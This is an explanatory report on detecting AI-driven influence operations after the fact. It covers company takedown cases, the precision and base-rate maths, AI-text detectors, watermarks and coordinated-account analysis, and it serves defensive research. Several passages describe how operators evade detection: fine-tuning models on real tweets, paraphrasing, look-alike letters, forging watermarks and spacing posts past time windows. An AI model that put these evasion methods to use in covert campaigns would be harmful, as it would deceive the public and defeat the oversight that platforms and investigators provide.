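# Detecting AI-driven influence operations after the fact: methods and evidence

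## What counts as detecting an AI-driven influence operation?

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments run them, as do marketing firms that will take either side for a fee. An operation is AI-driven when generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) does a substantial part of the work, such as writing posts or running the accounts that publish them.

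Investigators can often find AI-driven influence operations after they have run, mostly through records such as the logs of the AI company whose model wrote the posts, a social media platform's sign-up data, a leaked document or a careless web registration. The posts are much weaker evidence, because AI can now easily word every message differently. A loud campaign still tends to stand out, but a quiet one may leave outsiders very little to find if it uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines without its maker seeing how they use it. Nobody knows how many of these quiet campaigns there have been.

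Definitions differ a little between companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by people who conceal who they are or what they want. Facebook's older term is "coordinated inauthentic behavior", and *Disambiguating Disinformation* (2022) splits its definition into deception through fake accounts, orchestration, and a strategic goal. Neither company requires the content to be false. In a statement quoted in *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020), Facebook explained that it acts on behaviour because most of what these campaigns share isn't provably false and would be acceptable political talk from authentic people. These definitions can therefore cover a campaign of entirely true statements but exclude a lie that a minister tells on television under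 her own name.

Before generative AI, running an influence operation took a lot of staff. Older bot farms, networks of fake accounts that mimic ordinary users, were also easier to spot because their operators repeated themselves, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*. In July 2024 the US Justice Department disrupted a Kremlin-backed bot farm that used AI-generated personas on X, including "Sue Williamson" and "Ricardo Abbott", to pose as pro-Russian Americans.

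### The work that AI does

Much of what influence operators use AI for is office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes people linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, who wrote prompts in Russian to generate posts in Russian, English and Spanish. They also generated batches of comments, which then appeared on accounts with no declared tie to Rybar. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators in China who asked for cartoons of President Trump that left out Xi Jinping, code to automate logins on several platforms, and help polishing their work reports.

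Influence operations also often use invented people. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that an Iranian operation OpenAI shut down in October 2026 used seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* says the operation also engaged in mass commenting. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes what may be the oddest example. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had the company's model, Claude, draft staff contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, along with a three-strike procedure for firing people.

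Using AI to run the accounts themselves is newer. A New York Times report, reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), described hundreds of AI agents (AI models that plan and act with little human input) opening fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filling them with false posts. People familiar with the campaigns called them crude.

That fits what Graphika's analysts had found a year earlier. *Cheap Tricks*, their November 2025 study of several well-known operations, concluded that AI had increased speed and scale while the content stayed poor. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can also improve quality, but leaves open whether any of these effects changes public opinion.

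How much AI makes an operation "AI-driven" is a judgement call. Most of the Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 would still exist without AI. It centred on the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with a website full of scholarly articles. ChatGPT wrote social media posts promoting the site, but the articles came from elsewhere. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copies of other people's work.

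### Four findings that are easy to confuse

When a company announces that it has detected an AI influence operation, it may mean that AI made the content, that the accounts were coordinated or inauthentic, that a particular sponsor was behind them, or that the operation had an effect. Here, accounts are coordinated if they act together more than chance or shared interest would explain, and inauthentic if they misrepresent who runs them. In *Finding Language Models in Influence Operations*, Goldstein and Lohn (2023) treated finding an operation and recognising AI text as separate problems, and identifying the sponsor and measuring the effect are separate problems too.

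In an invented case, the town of Port Ellery votes on whether to sell its harbour to a shipping company. Sixty accounts praise the sale online for six weeks, and voters narrowly approve it.

Suppose an AI company searches its logs and finds that one customer used its model to generate most of the posts under investigation. This shows that AI wrote those posts, but not that they were part of an influence operation. The customer could be the local chamber of commerce, which sent suggested wording to members who then posted it under their own names.

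Suppose instead that nobody has the logs, but the social media platform can see that someone opened all sixty accounts on two afternoons, from the same three phones, using strangers' photos. The platform can tell that the accounts are inauthentic and act together, but not whether AI wrote the posts or who paid for the operation.

Suppose instead that a clerk at the shipping company leaks an invoice for "online community support". The invoice identifies a sponsor, but it doesn't show which accounts the money bought or whether the contractor used AI or even did any work.

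Showing that the posts had an effect requires another kind of evidence. Suppose a university had been interviewing the same two thousand residents every week, and those who saw the posts moved towards supporting the sale more than otherwise similar neighbours who didn't. Then the posts plausibly had an effect, though they would have had the same effect if sixty sincere residents had written them. The narrow result alone doesn't show that the posts had an effect, because the sale might have won anyway.

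Under the definition, detecting an AI-driven influence operation requires at least good evidence of an organised, disguised effort and good evidence that AI did a substantial part of it. Identifying the sponsor makes the finding far more useful, but an operation still counts if it has no known sponsor and no readers.

Real investigations rarely get all four. AI use alone proves little: in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. The reverse happens too. In its June 2026 investigation OpenAI came across X accounts complaining that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. None appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. They did keep reposting and interacting with accounts that had, and OpenAI judged them likely part of the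 same network. (OpenAI can only rule out its own models, so some other company's AI may have written the complaints.)

Attribution, a reasoned finding about who ran or paid for an operation, is often incomplete. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency after the sites had published almost identical articles on the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. The agency's customers remain unconfirmed. In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI concluded that the ChatGPT users were "very likely" in Russia, but could not determine how they were connected to a handful of real people in Israel who seem to have represented the institute. Fortune (2026) reported that the institute rejects the claim that it isn't a legitimate think tank.

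Evidence of effect is the weakest of the four in almost every case. One Rybar-linked user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most-seen tweet had more than 150,000 views and the least-seen had 57. The first account had over 600,000 followers and the second had 827, which probably explains the gap better than anything about the text. View counts don't establish that anybody changed their mind, and neither does a high grade on the Breakout Scale, which investigators commonly use to grade how far an operation's material spread. The scale's six steps run from one community on one platform up to a policy response or violence. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles, but Anthropic put it at Category Two, with no sign of spread beyond its own sites and accounts.

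### What the passage of time adds and removes

Investigators who examine an operation after the fact can see the whole sequence of events. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes how Doppelgänger, a Russian operation known for cloning news sites, registered three look-alike domains on one day in May 2025 and held them in reserve for 17 months, until the weeks before the US midterms. In May 2025 those registrations would have meant little to anyone. Web archives also help reconstruct the sequence. Fortune checked old copies of the Burke Institute's site and found that it existed by February 2025 but had published nothing before October. OpenAI's sample includes articles from September, so the two accounts don't quite agree. Backdated articles or a gap in the archive would explain the difference, and either is a reason to treat such dates with some care.

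Later evidence can also explain old, puzzling incidents. In August 2023, false reports spread online that the Chinese dissident Jie Lijian had died, with obituaries and gravestones. OpenAI later found a user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose prompts described just such a campaign.

Leaked documents can also expose influence operations. In 2025 researchers obtained internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) linked the company to AI influence work in Taiwan and Hong Kong. A Lawfare podcast on the documents covered operations aimed at Hong Kong's 2020 protests and Taiwan's 2024 election, so some of this activity came to light years later. One internal dossier listed 117 members of the US Congress as targets, according to The Regulatory Review. Company documents need checking, though, because Goldstein and Lohn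 warn that propaganda firms have a motive to exaggerate their use of AI to look more effective than they are.

But evidence disappears fast, often because a platform has rightly removed it. Alethea estimates that Doppelgänger's accounts produced 150,000 or more quote-posts between 7 and 9 October 2026. By 10 October about 38,000 were still visible, because X had suspended many of the accounts behind them. An outside researcher who started the following week would have seen what looked like a much smaller operation. The platform may keep copies of what it removes, but outsiders can study them only if it agrees to share them. AI companies' logs raise a similar problem. Goldstein and Lohn asked in 2023 whether the companies store user records at all, and for how long. Once a company has deleted a log, it can't check that log against posts that turn up later.

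Detecting an operation after the fact also means losing the chance to act early. An AI company sometimes sees an operation while its operators are still putting it together, and Anthropic stopped several before they had an audience. A finding that arrives after election day can support sanctions, prosecutions or better defences next time, but it is too late to inform voters.

### Measuring a method's mistakes

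Any method that sorts accounts into suspicious and ordinary will miss some operation accounts and wrongly flag some ordinary ones. Recall is the share of operation accounts that the method finds. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary accounts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation, and it matters most to people accused of taking part.

Precision depends heavily on how rare operation accounts are. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to an operation, and a method has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, which sounds excellent. It flags 900 of the 1,000 operation accounts. It also flags 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990 ordinary people. Of 10,890 flags, 900 are right, or about 8%. With *b* for the operation's share of all accounts (the base rate), the general rule is:

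precision = (recall × *b*) / (recall × *b* + false positive rate × (1 − *b*))

The rarity in this example is realistic. In all four cases in *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024), operation accounts made up much less than 1% of the total. Yet the same paper mentions earlier work that assumed between two and 25 authentic accounts for every inauthentic one, and *Thinking Taxonomically about Fake Accounts* (2020) notes that some researchers pick a base rate arbitrarily or assume an even split. The choice transforms the result, even though the method stays the same:

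| Ordinary accounts per operation account | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 20 | 98% |
| 25 | 900 | 250 | 78% |
| 999 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

For at least half of the flagged accounts in the last row to belong to the operation, the method would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%, roughly a tenth of its current rate. The list is still useful even though only 8% of the accounts on it belong to the operation. An investigator would have to open about a thousand accounts at random to find one from the operation, but only about twelve from the list. The list is therefore a decent place to start looking, but it would be a terrible basis for suspending anyone.

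Investigators can estimate precision by checking a sample of the flagged accounts. Recall is harder to estimate because it also depends on the accounts that the method missed. Measuring it requires ground truth (certain knowledge of which accounts belonged to the operation), and real platforms offer almost none. Researchers usually rely instead on lists of accounts that platforms have removed. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) point out in *TeleTwin* that these lists are incomplete and biased towards what platforms already know how to catch, so they created their own ground truth by planting AI-written campaigns among real Telegram channels.

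Their results also show that a method can have a high AUC, a summary score common in this research, and still put few operation accounts at the top of its list. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random operation account above a random ordinary one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the quietest campaigns, ten planted channels each pushed the campaign's message once a day among up to 195 ordinary channels. A method that compares posts by meaning scored an AUC of 0.94 when AI paraphrased a shared text, and 0.87 when each channel restated the claim in its own voice. Yet the ten most suspicious channels included, on average, only one planted channel in the paraphrased campaign and 0.3 in the other. At an AUC of 0.94, an average planted channel still ranks below 6% of the ordinary ones, which is about twelve channels out of 195, enough to fill the top ten.

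## Can a post, image or video show that AI made it?

A single social media post seldom contains enough evidence to show that AI wrote it. Detectors can do very well on posts from an ordinary chatbot if they were trained on many examples from the same model. They do much worse when an operator first trains the model on real tweets, which costs a few dollars. Many posts from one account are better evidence, because weak clues add up and an operator occasionally posts something only a chatbot would write. But even proof that AI wrote a post is poor evidence of an influence operation, since many ordinary people now write with AI.

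### Scoring how predictable a text is

A language model writes by repeatedly estimating how likely each possible next word is and picking one of the likelier ones. A detector can run a suspicious text through a language model and record the probability the model gives each word, based on the words before it. AI text tends to score as more predictable than human text.

On its own this is a crude test, because people write predictable sentences too ("Happy birthday, hope you have a great day"). DetectGPT, an influential method from 2023, therefore compares each text with altered copies of itself. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) summarise the idea in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. The detector makes many small changes to the text and scores how probable each version is under a model. If a model wrote the original, most changes lower the score, because the model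 already chose words it rated as probable. A human writer's choices follow the model's ratings less closely, so the changes lower the score less and sometimes raise it.

Fast-DetectGPT, a successor, is much faster because it skips the altered copies and instead checks which other words the model would have generated at each point. Binoculars, another successor, uses two similar open-weight models. It measures how improbable the text is according to one model, relative to how improbable the other model's predictions are according to that same model. This corrects for unusual topics, which make text look improbable regardless of who wrote it.

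Fast-DetectGPT works best when it scores a text with the same model that wrote it, but investigators rarely have that model. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) tested substitutes for it, using posts from a small Llama model that they had trained on 800 tweets. The AUC was 0.82 when the model scored its own posts, and 0.69 when the scorer was another copy of the model trained in the same way on 2,000 tweets. The plain Llama model, with no training on tweets, did slightly better, at 0.72.

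Paraphrasing also makes AI text harder to detect. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues used a small AI model to paraphrase news passages written by GPT-2, an early language model. This lowered the AUC of DetectGPT, a detector of AI text, from 0.965 to 0.598, where 0.5 is chance. Both models are now outdated, and an operator today can get a far better paraphrase for almost no money.

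### Trained classifiers and fine-tuned models

A classifier learns to distinguish human text from AI text using thousands of labelled examples. It can pick up on any pattern that separates the two, including patterns no researcher thought to look for. It can also learn patterns specific to one model and then fail on text from another.

Dawkins and colleagues tested both kinds of detector on short English posts. They collected 11,000 human tweets on 11 divisive topics, such as abortion and Brexit, all from before March 2022, when AI text was still rare. They then asked GPT-4o and three other models to write tweets on the same topics with the same stances. Finally, they fine-tuned (further trained) each model on up to 2,000 unrelated tweets so that it would pick up the style. This cost between 3 cents and $26 per model and took at most three hours.

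Half of the posts in each test were human, so guessing would score 50%:

| Who or what judged the posts | Accuracy on ordinary GPT-4o | Accuracy on fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on posts from the same model | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Binoculars with its standard cut-off | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

Ordinary GPT-4o wrote longer tweets than people do, with far more emojis and hardly any links or mentions of other users. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated most of those differences. Even the 71.6% is a best case, because achieving it requires the investigator to have labelled posts from the operator's private model. A classifier trained on ordinary GPT-4o and tested on the fine-tuned version scored 50.5%.

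That study covered only English. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, covered 17 languages on Telegram and Reddit. They had a model build a profile of a real user from old messages, then write a reply in a thread where that user had replied, at about the same length. They also replaced long dashes and curly quotation marks in its replies, two well-known signs of AI text, unless the user already used them.

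Ready-made detectors reached AUCs of only 0.60 to 0.70 on these messages. A classifier that the researchers trained on the same kind of imitation reached 0.97 on users it had never seen. It scored 0.92 on messages under 50 characters and 0.99 on those over 150. AUCs were between 0.93 and 0.98 in every language except Chinese, where the AUC was 0.73. Text from the larger of the two generating models was harder to detect, which is a bad sign for detectors because models have improved so much since. The researchers used only prompting and acknowledge that fine-tuning could produce closer imitations.

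Operators can also replace letters with look-alikes from other alphabets. *CEAID* (2025), a benchmark for Central European languages, describes earlier work in which this was especially effective at fooling multilingual detectors.

This would matter less if false alarms were very rare. In *Beyond Speculation*, Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce them by combining two classifiers. They labelled a text as AI only if one classifier identified it as AI with complete confidence and the other did not rule it out. For Arabic, German, Italian and Russian, they ignored one classifier's confident results because it had wrongly flagged more than 10% of human texts. On social media posts in 22 languages, the combination detected half of the AI posts and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the human ones.

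The base-rate problem applies here too. If AI wrote 2% of posts, slightly more than half of the flags would be wrong. Macko and colleagues reported precision of 93% or better, but they measured it on test sets where AI wrote about half of the texts or more. Among posts that professional fact-checkers had examined, they flagged 0.93% of those from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. False alarms alone could produce roughly that number. They flagged 1.85% of the posts from 2023, so the rise is probably real, but a good share of the individual flags may be wrong.

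### When the text gives the game away

Sometimes the text of a post is enough to show that AI wrote it. In 2023 ChatGPT often refused improper requests with a stock reply that contained the phrase "as an AI language model", and careless operators let their software post the refusals. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched about seven months of Twitter for the phrase and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts.

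Most of those accounts were innocent. Yang and Menczer checked 100 of them by hand and judged that 76 were probably people sharing or joking about ChatGPT's answers. Among the rest, they noticed accounts that kept linking to the same three dubious websites, one of which was fox8.news. Searching for those links led them to 1,140 accounts, which they named the fox8 botnet. The bots followed each other in a dense cluster, used stolen selfies, and mostly promoted cryptocurrency. In about 81% of their accidental confessions, ChatGPT was declining to write something harmful. (Prompts for harmful text are also the likeliest to trigger a refusal, so this doesn't mean that most of the botnet's posts were harmful.)

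Botometer, a leading tool for spotting bots, caught almost none of the 1,140 fox8 bots, and GPTZero also missed them, giving their tweets scores near zero. Yang and Menczer compared the botnet with the 7,972 other accounts that had used the phrase. Together the two groups make up all 9,112 accounts that had used it, so every known fox8 bot had used it at least once. If the same operator ran bots that never did, the count leaves them out.

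Yang and Menczer expected such slips to die out, because a simple keyword filter would catch them. Some operators apparently still don't use one. In the newsletter *The robots are trying to destroy democracy, but first, a typo*, endhitz relays Graphika's finding that fake news sites in Russian and Chinese state campaigns accidentally published raw AI prompts in their headlines. In October 2026, the software developer friga described in *The Only Comment on My Post About Reviewing AI Was a Bot* a comment bot that had posted its own instructions under a blog post. That bot wasn't part of an influence operation, but it was making the same mistake three years later. Searching for slips takes little effort and is still worth doing, but it finds the careless operators and doesn't show how many careful ones there are.

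### The limit on one post, and what many posts add

Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit on how well any possible detector can perform, so improving detectors can only help so much with a single post. The limit depends on total variation distance (TV), which measures how much machine text and human text differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they are fully separable.

TV is also the largest possible gap between the share of AI posts that a test flags and the share of human posts that it flags. At TV = 0.2, a test that flags 1% of human posts can catch at most 21% of AI posts, and one that flags 30% of human posts can catch at most 50%. Averaging this best case over all false positive rates gives the ceiling:

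AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At TV = 0.2, the ceiling on AUC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. Paraphrasing and fine-tuning can lower TV. But the formula doesn't determine how small TV is in practice, and it can be large. Trokhymovych and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.97 on their own messages, which is possible only if TV was at least about 0.75 for those messages.

Chakraborty and colleagues accepted the ceiling but objected to the idea of judging one post at a time, since an investigator can usually collect many posts from a suspicious account. With *n* independent posts from one source, they showed that:

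separability ≥ 1 − 2·exp(−*n*·TV²/2)

Separability here is the total variation distance (TV) between collections of *n* posts. If the TV for a single post is 0.2, the formula guarantees a TV of at least about 0.26 for 50 posts and 0.96 for 200.

For example, suppose a tidy closing remark appears in 50% of AI posts and 30% of human posts. One such remark proves very little, but over 200 posts, an AI account would have about 100 of them and a human account about 60. If the investigator labels accounts with more than 80 as AI, the chance of mislabeling an AI account is less than 2%, and so is the chance of mislabeling a human one. The formula's guarantee is conservative. In this example, 50 posts would give a separability of about 0.85, compared with the guaranteed 0.26. The number of posts needed rises steeply as AI text gets closer to human text. If TV is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the same guarantee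 takes four times as many posts.

The fox8 accounts show the effect in real data. When Trokhymovych and colleagues ran their classifiers on single fox8 tweets, the best AUC was 0.72. Averaging the scores of 20 tweets per account raised it to about 0.97, and averaging all the available tweets raised it to 0.99. The researchers point out that these were bots from 2023 that had already revealed themselves, so better ones could be much harder to detect. The human tweets were also years older than the bots' tweets, which may have made the two groups easier to tell apart for reasons unrelated to AI.

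Pooling posts works only if the investigator knows which ones belong together. For a single account, the username is usually enough. But an operator can spread 200 posts over 200 accounts, as the Rybar-linked user did on a small scale by placing six tweets on six accounts. The investigator would then have to find the network before pooling its posts, even though the purpose of pooling them was to find the network. Including unrelated posts can also hide the signal. In the example above, if only 10 of the 200 posts came from the operation, the expected number of tidy remarks would be 62 instead of 60, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

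The posts also need to be reasonably independent. Chakraborty and colleagues worked out a version for posts that depend on one another, but it requires more posts. A detector's mistakes can also be dependent, in which case averaging doesn't remove them. Yang and Menczer built an account-level test from OpenAI's own AI-text detector, and it separated the fox8 bots from human accounts fairly well. But it also flagged 815 (41%) of 1,986 random Twitter accounts. When they examined the 250 highest scorers by hand, only a few looked suspicious. Many had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the detector gave high scores to "thank you" and "amen". OpenAI later withdrew the detector because it wasn't reliable.

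### Watermarks and signed origin data

A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI company builds into its model's output, so that a detector can look for a known pattern instead of guessing from style. The best-known example is SynthID, Google's watermark for text, images, audio and video. In images it changes the pixels too little for people to notice, and in text it slightly shifts the model's choice of words.

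Sadasivan and colleagues describe a simple text watermark. Before the model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), a secret rule selects a "green list" of tokens from the vocabulary, based on the previous token. The model then favours green tokens. Anyone with the rule can rebuild the lists and count how many tokens in a text are green.

Watermarks are harder to detect reliably in short texts. Suppose half of all tokens are green by chance, and the watermark raises this to 70%. A watermarked article of 300 tokens would have about 210 green ones, and ordinary writing of that length would practically never have that many. A watermarked post of 40 tokens would have about 28, but a little under 1% of ordinary posts of that length would reach 28 by chance, which would mean many false alarms on a platform with millions of posts a day.

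Paraphrasing weakens the signal too, because the new wording no longer follows the green lists. At a false positive rate of 1%, Sadasivan and colleagues detected 99.8% of watermarked passages of about 300 tokens. That fell to 81% or 55% after one round of AI paraphrasing, depending on the paraphraser, and to less than 20% after five rounds. Even a match isn't quite proof, at least for a watermark this simple, because the watermark can be forged. By querying a watermarked model a million times, they learned enough of its green lists to write text by hand that the detector flagged as watermarked.

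Under C2PA, an open standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, a camera, editing program or AI generator attaches a cryptographically signed record of what made the file and how it has changed since. If somebody later alters the file or the record without signing again, the signature check fails. A genuine photograph with a false caption still passes, because the check covers the file's origin, not whether the picture is truthful. Screenshots don't preserve the record, and neither do many uploads to social media.

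A valid watermark or signed record can therefore be strong evidence that AI made something, but the lack of one is almost no evidence that AI didn't. An operator who runs an open-weight model can switch the watermark off, or choose a model that never had one.

European law now requires some of this marking. The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). Companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and makers of generators must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in machine-readable form. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose them. They must also disclose AI text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

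Generators already on the market in August had extra time, until 2 December 2026, to start marking their output, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*. That date has passed, so the marking duty now covers both old and new generators. There is a code of practice for marking, but the law firm Cobalt notes that it is voluntary. Another law firm, Reed Smith, adds that nobody has to mark images, audio, video or text generated before 2 August 2026. An investigator looking at an earlier campaign therefore can't expect to find marks, and people running covert campaigns seem unlikely to label their posts.

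### Images and video

AI-made profile pictures used to be easier to identify than AI-written text. Many fake accounts in earlier operations had portraits made by generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator. Popular GANs placed the eyes at almost the same spot in every portrait, so an analyst could overlay a few dozen profile pictures and see the eyes line up. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025) traces the shift in AI-made profile pictures from GANs to newer generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. These can show a person in any pose or setting, so checking eye alignment no longer works on their pictures.

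Stop News, a Russia-linked operation, ran a TikTok account with an AI-generated newsreader who praised Russia and whose appearance changed several times in the first half of 2025. The operators planned their most elaborate videos with ChatGPT, so OpenAI could describe the process from its record of their requests. They generated a script in Russian, cut it into two-sentence pieces, asked for a video prompt for each piece, and had the whole script translated into French. They then apparently gave the prompts to another company's video model, so a watermark from OpenAI's own video tools would not have helped identify the videos.

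Invented presenters are now common. In *Pundit by Prompt*, Sadek and Turner (2026) found more than 300 accounts and channels on YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, X and smaller sites that posted or promoted clips with recurring AI personas or deepfakes of public figures. An investigator who finds the same invented commentator on several channels has reason to look for a common operator, whether or not software can prove that the face is synthetic.

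These investigations of real campaigns didn't test detectors, so they don't show how often a detector would miss a fake image or flag a real video. The text studies are a reason to be cautious about high scores that image or video detectors get on their makers' own examples. One text detector, OSM-Det, had an AUC of 0.999 on the kind of data it was trained on but 0.62 on tweets from fox8.

### Why AI writing no longer suggests deceit

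In early 2023, an account that secretly posted ChatGPT's output was unusual enough to deserve a closer look. Today the owner of such an account may only want help with spelling or with writing in a second language. Dawkins and colleagues make this point, and warn that detectors may wrongly flag some groups of people more than others, depending on their language skills.

The best data on whether AI-written news is more likely to be fake come from Macko and colleagues, who ran their pair of classifiers on English news articles about US elections from April to October 2023. Other researchers had already labelled each article real or fake. The classifiers flagged 2.6% of the real articles and 3.3% of the fake ones as AI-written. If an investigator initially thought an article had a 50% chance of being fake, a flag should raise that estimate to about 56%. The articles are three years old, and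 the gap may have changed since. But as more honest writers use AI, a flag is likely to become even weaker evidence of dishonesty.

Some openly AI-run accounts are useful. X lets AI contributors write Community Notes, the short corrections that appear under misleading posts. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2025) report in *Briefing* that the eight AI contributors at the time wrote many notes, and that their notes were more likely than those of other contributors to be rated helpful.

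Evidence of AI authorship can still support a larger case when it contradicts what an account claims about who writes its posts. For example, if an account claims to belong to a retired nurse who types up her own memories, strong evidence that AI wrote all 400 of its posts would contradict that claim.

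## How are accounts that act together found?

Investigators usually look for coordinated accounts by comparing accounts in pairs and picking out groups that act more alike than independent people should. They don't need to know who or what wrote the posts, so they can use this method to find a network before pooling its posts. The method has found large parts of many past operations, but almost all the tests used accounts that a platform had already caught. It also picks out activists, fans and newsrooms, so a group of similar accounts is only a lead, and investigators usually need other evidence to show that the accounts are fake.

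### The standard procedure

Much of the later work adapts a procedure that Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out for Twitter. It assumes that ordinary users act somewhat independently, so a surprising lack of independence is suspicious. In slightly simplified form, an investigator takes these steps:

1. Choose a trace, meaning some recorded behaviour that members of an operation might have in common, such as a link, an image, a series of hashtags, a repost or a posting time.
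2. Drop accounts that left too few traces to judge.
3. Record which account left which trace.
4. Give rare traces more weight, because thousands of strangers may share the same popular video.
5. Compute a similarity score for every pair of accounts.
6. Keep only unusually strong ties, often the top 0.5% or 1%.
7. Read off the clusters that the remaining ties form, and inspect them by hand.

For example, suppose account A shares links 1, 2, 3 and 4, account B shares links 2, 3, 4 and 5, and account C shares links 4, 6, 7 and 8. The usual score is cosine similarity, which is 0 for accounts with nothing in common and 1 for accounts that share exactly the same links. If every link counts equally, the formula is:

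similarity = links that both shared / √(links the first shared × links the second shared)

A and B have three links in common, so their similarity is 3/√(4 × 4) = 0.75. A and C have only link 4 in common, which gives 0.25.

But link 4 may be the day's biggest news story. Suppose the three accounts come from a collection of 1,000, and 100 of those accounts shared link 4 while only 10 shared each of the other links. A common weight is the logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that shared the link. In base 10, link 4 gets log(1,000/100) = 1, and every other link gets log(1,000/10) = 2. The squared weights of each account's four links add up to 4 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 13. The links that A and B have in common contribute 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, so their similarity is 9/13, or 0.69. A and C get 1/13, or 0.08. The weighting makes A nine times as similar to B as to C, up from three times.

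The trace researchers compare determines what kind of group they find. Pacheco and colleagues looked at usernames, which Twitter users can change, and found six accounts that had passed seven names among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt. The accounts seemed to be running fake fundraising campaigns on both sides. Among accounts posting pictures of the Hong Kong protests, 315 fell into three clusters, one supporting the protesters and two opposing them.

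In two of the three cases where Pacheco and colleagues could check, most coordinated accounts had low, human-like scores on versions of the bot detector Botometer, so a search for bots would have missed them.

A strict cut-off in step 6 flags fewer innocent users but misses more of the operation. A rule such as "keep the top 0.5% of ties" always keeps some ties, even if the data contain no operation.

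### Combining several traces

Different operations leave different traces. Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, compared five of them using 49 million tweets, including tweets from operations that Twitter had linked to six countries. The table gives the share of operation accounts that some of the resulting networks captured:

| Country | Very fast reposts | Shared links | Similar text | All five traces merged |
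|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 12% | 77% | 32% | 84% |
| Cuba | 71% | 44% | 73% | 97% |
| Iran | 22% | 61% | 64% | 87% |
| Russia | 34% | 94% | 90% | 97% |

These figures are closer to an upper limit than to a detector's recall, because ordinary accounts appear in the same networks and the investigator still has to separate them out. The usual method for this worked badly. With the strict cut-offs from earlier research, its average AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.61 depending on the trace, and even after Luceri and colleagues tuned the cut-offs using the correct answers, the range was only 0.52 to 0.72.

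They flagged accounts that resembled many well-connected accounts, even if each resemblance was weak, whereas the usual filter flags any account that closely resembles at least one other. This change improved precision by 0.42 on average, with about the same recall. They then merged the five networks, so that a tie in any of them connected two accounts, and reached an average AUC of 0.83.

However, Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* that an operator can have accounts like or follow random strangers. These meaningless ties can hide the real group in a merged network, so they keep each kind of behaviour on a separate layer and look for groups across the layers.

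They also borrow a formula from research on scientific co-authorship. If *n* accounts share a link, it adds 1/(*n* − 1) to the tie between any two of them, so a link shared by only two accounts adds 1 and one shared by 101 accounts adds 0.01. In their version, the amount added also shrinks as the time between the two posts grows. Many other methods use a fixed time window, which an operator can evade by spacing posts slightly further apart than the window.

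### Adding weak signs of fakery

*Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* combines what accounts talk about with weak signs that they may be fake. These signs, which it calls flags, include an empty profile description, fewer than 100 tweets in total, an unusual posting app and more than 100 tweets a day. Many ordinary people's accounts have at least one of these flags.

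The method first selects 40 hashtags with an unusually high share of flagged users. It accounts for the number of users, so a hashtag with 100 flagged users out of 200 is more suspicious than one with one out of two. It then sorts accounts into one large group that behaves like the average user and a few small suspect groups, each with its own mix of flags and hashtags.

Tweets about Xinjiang from early 2021 show why combining signs helps. Accounts from two Chinese campaigns made up about 0.3% of the total. In one campaign, 98% of the accounts had an empty profile, compared with 21% of accounts outside the operation, and 93% used the hashtag #xinjiang, compared with 12%. By Bayes' rule, an account with an empty profile has about a 1.4% chance of belonging to the operation. If it also used the hashtag, the chance rises to about 10%, assuming the two signs are otherwise unrelated.

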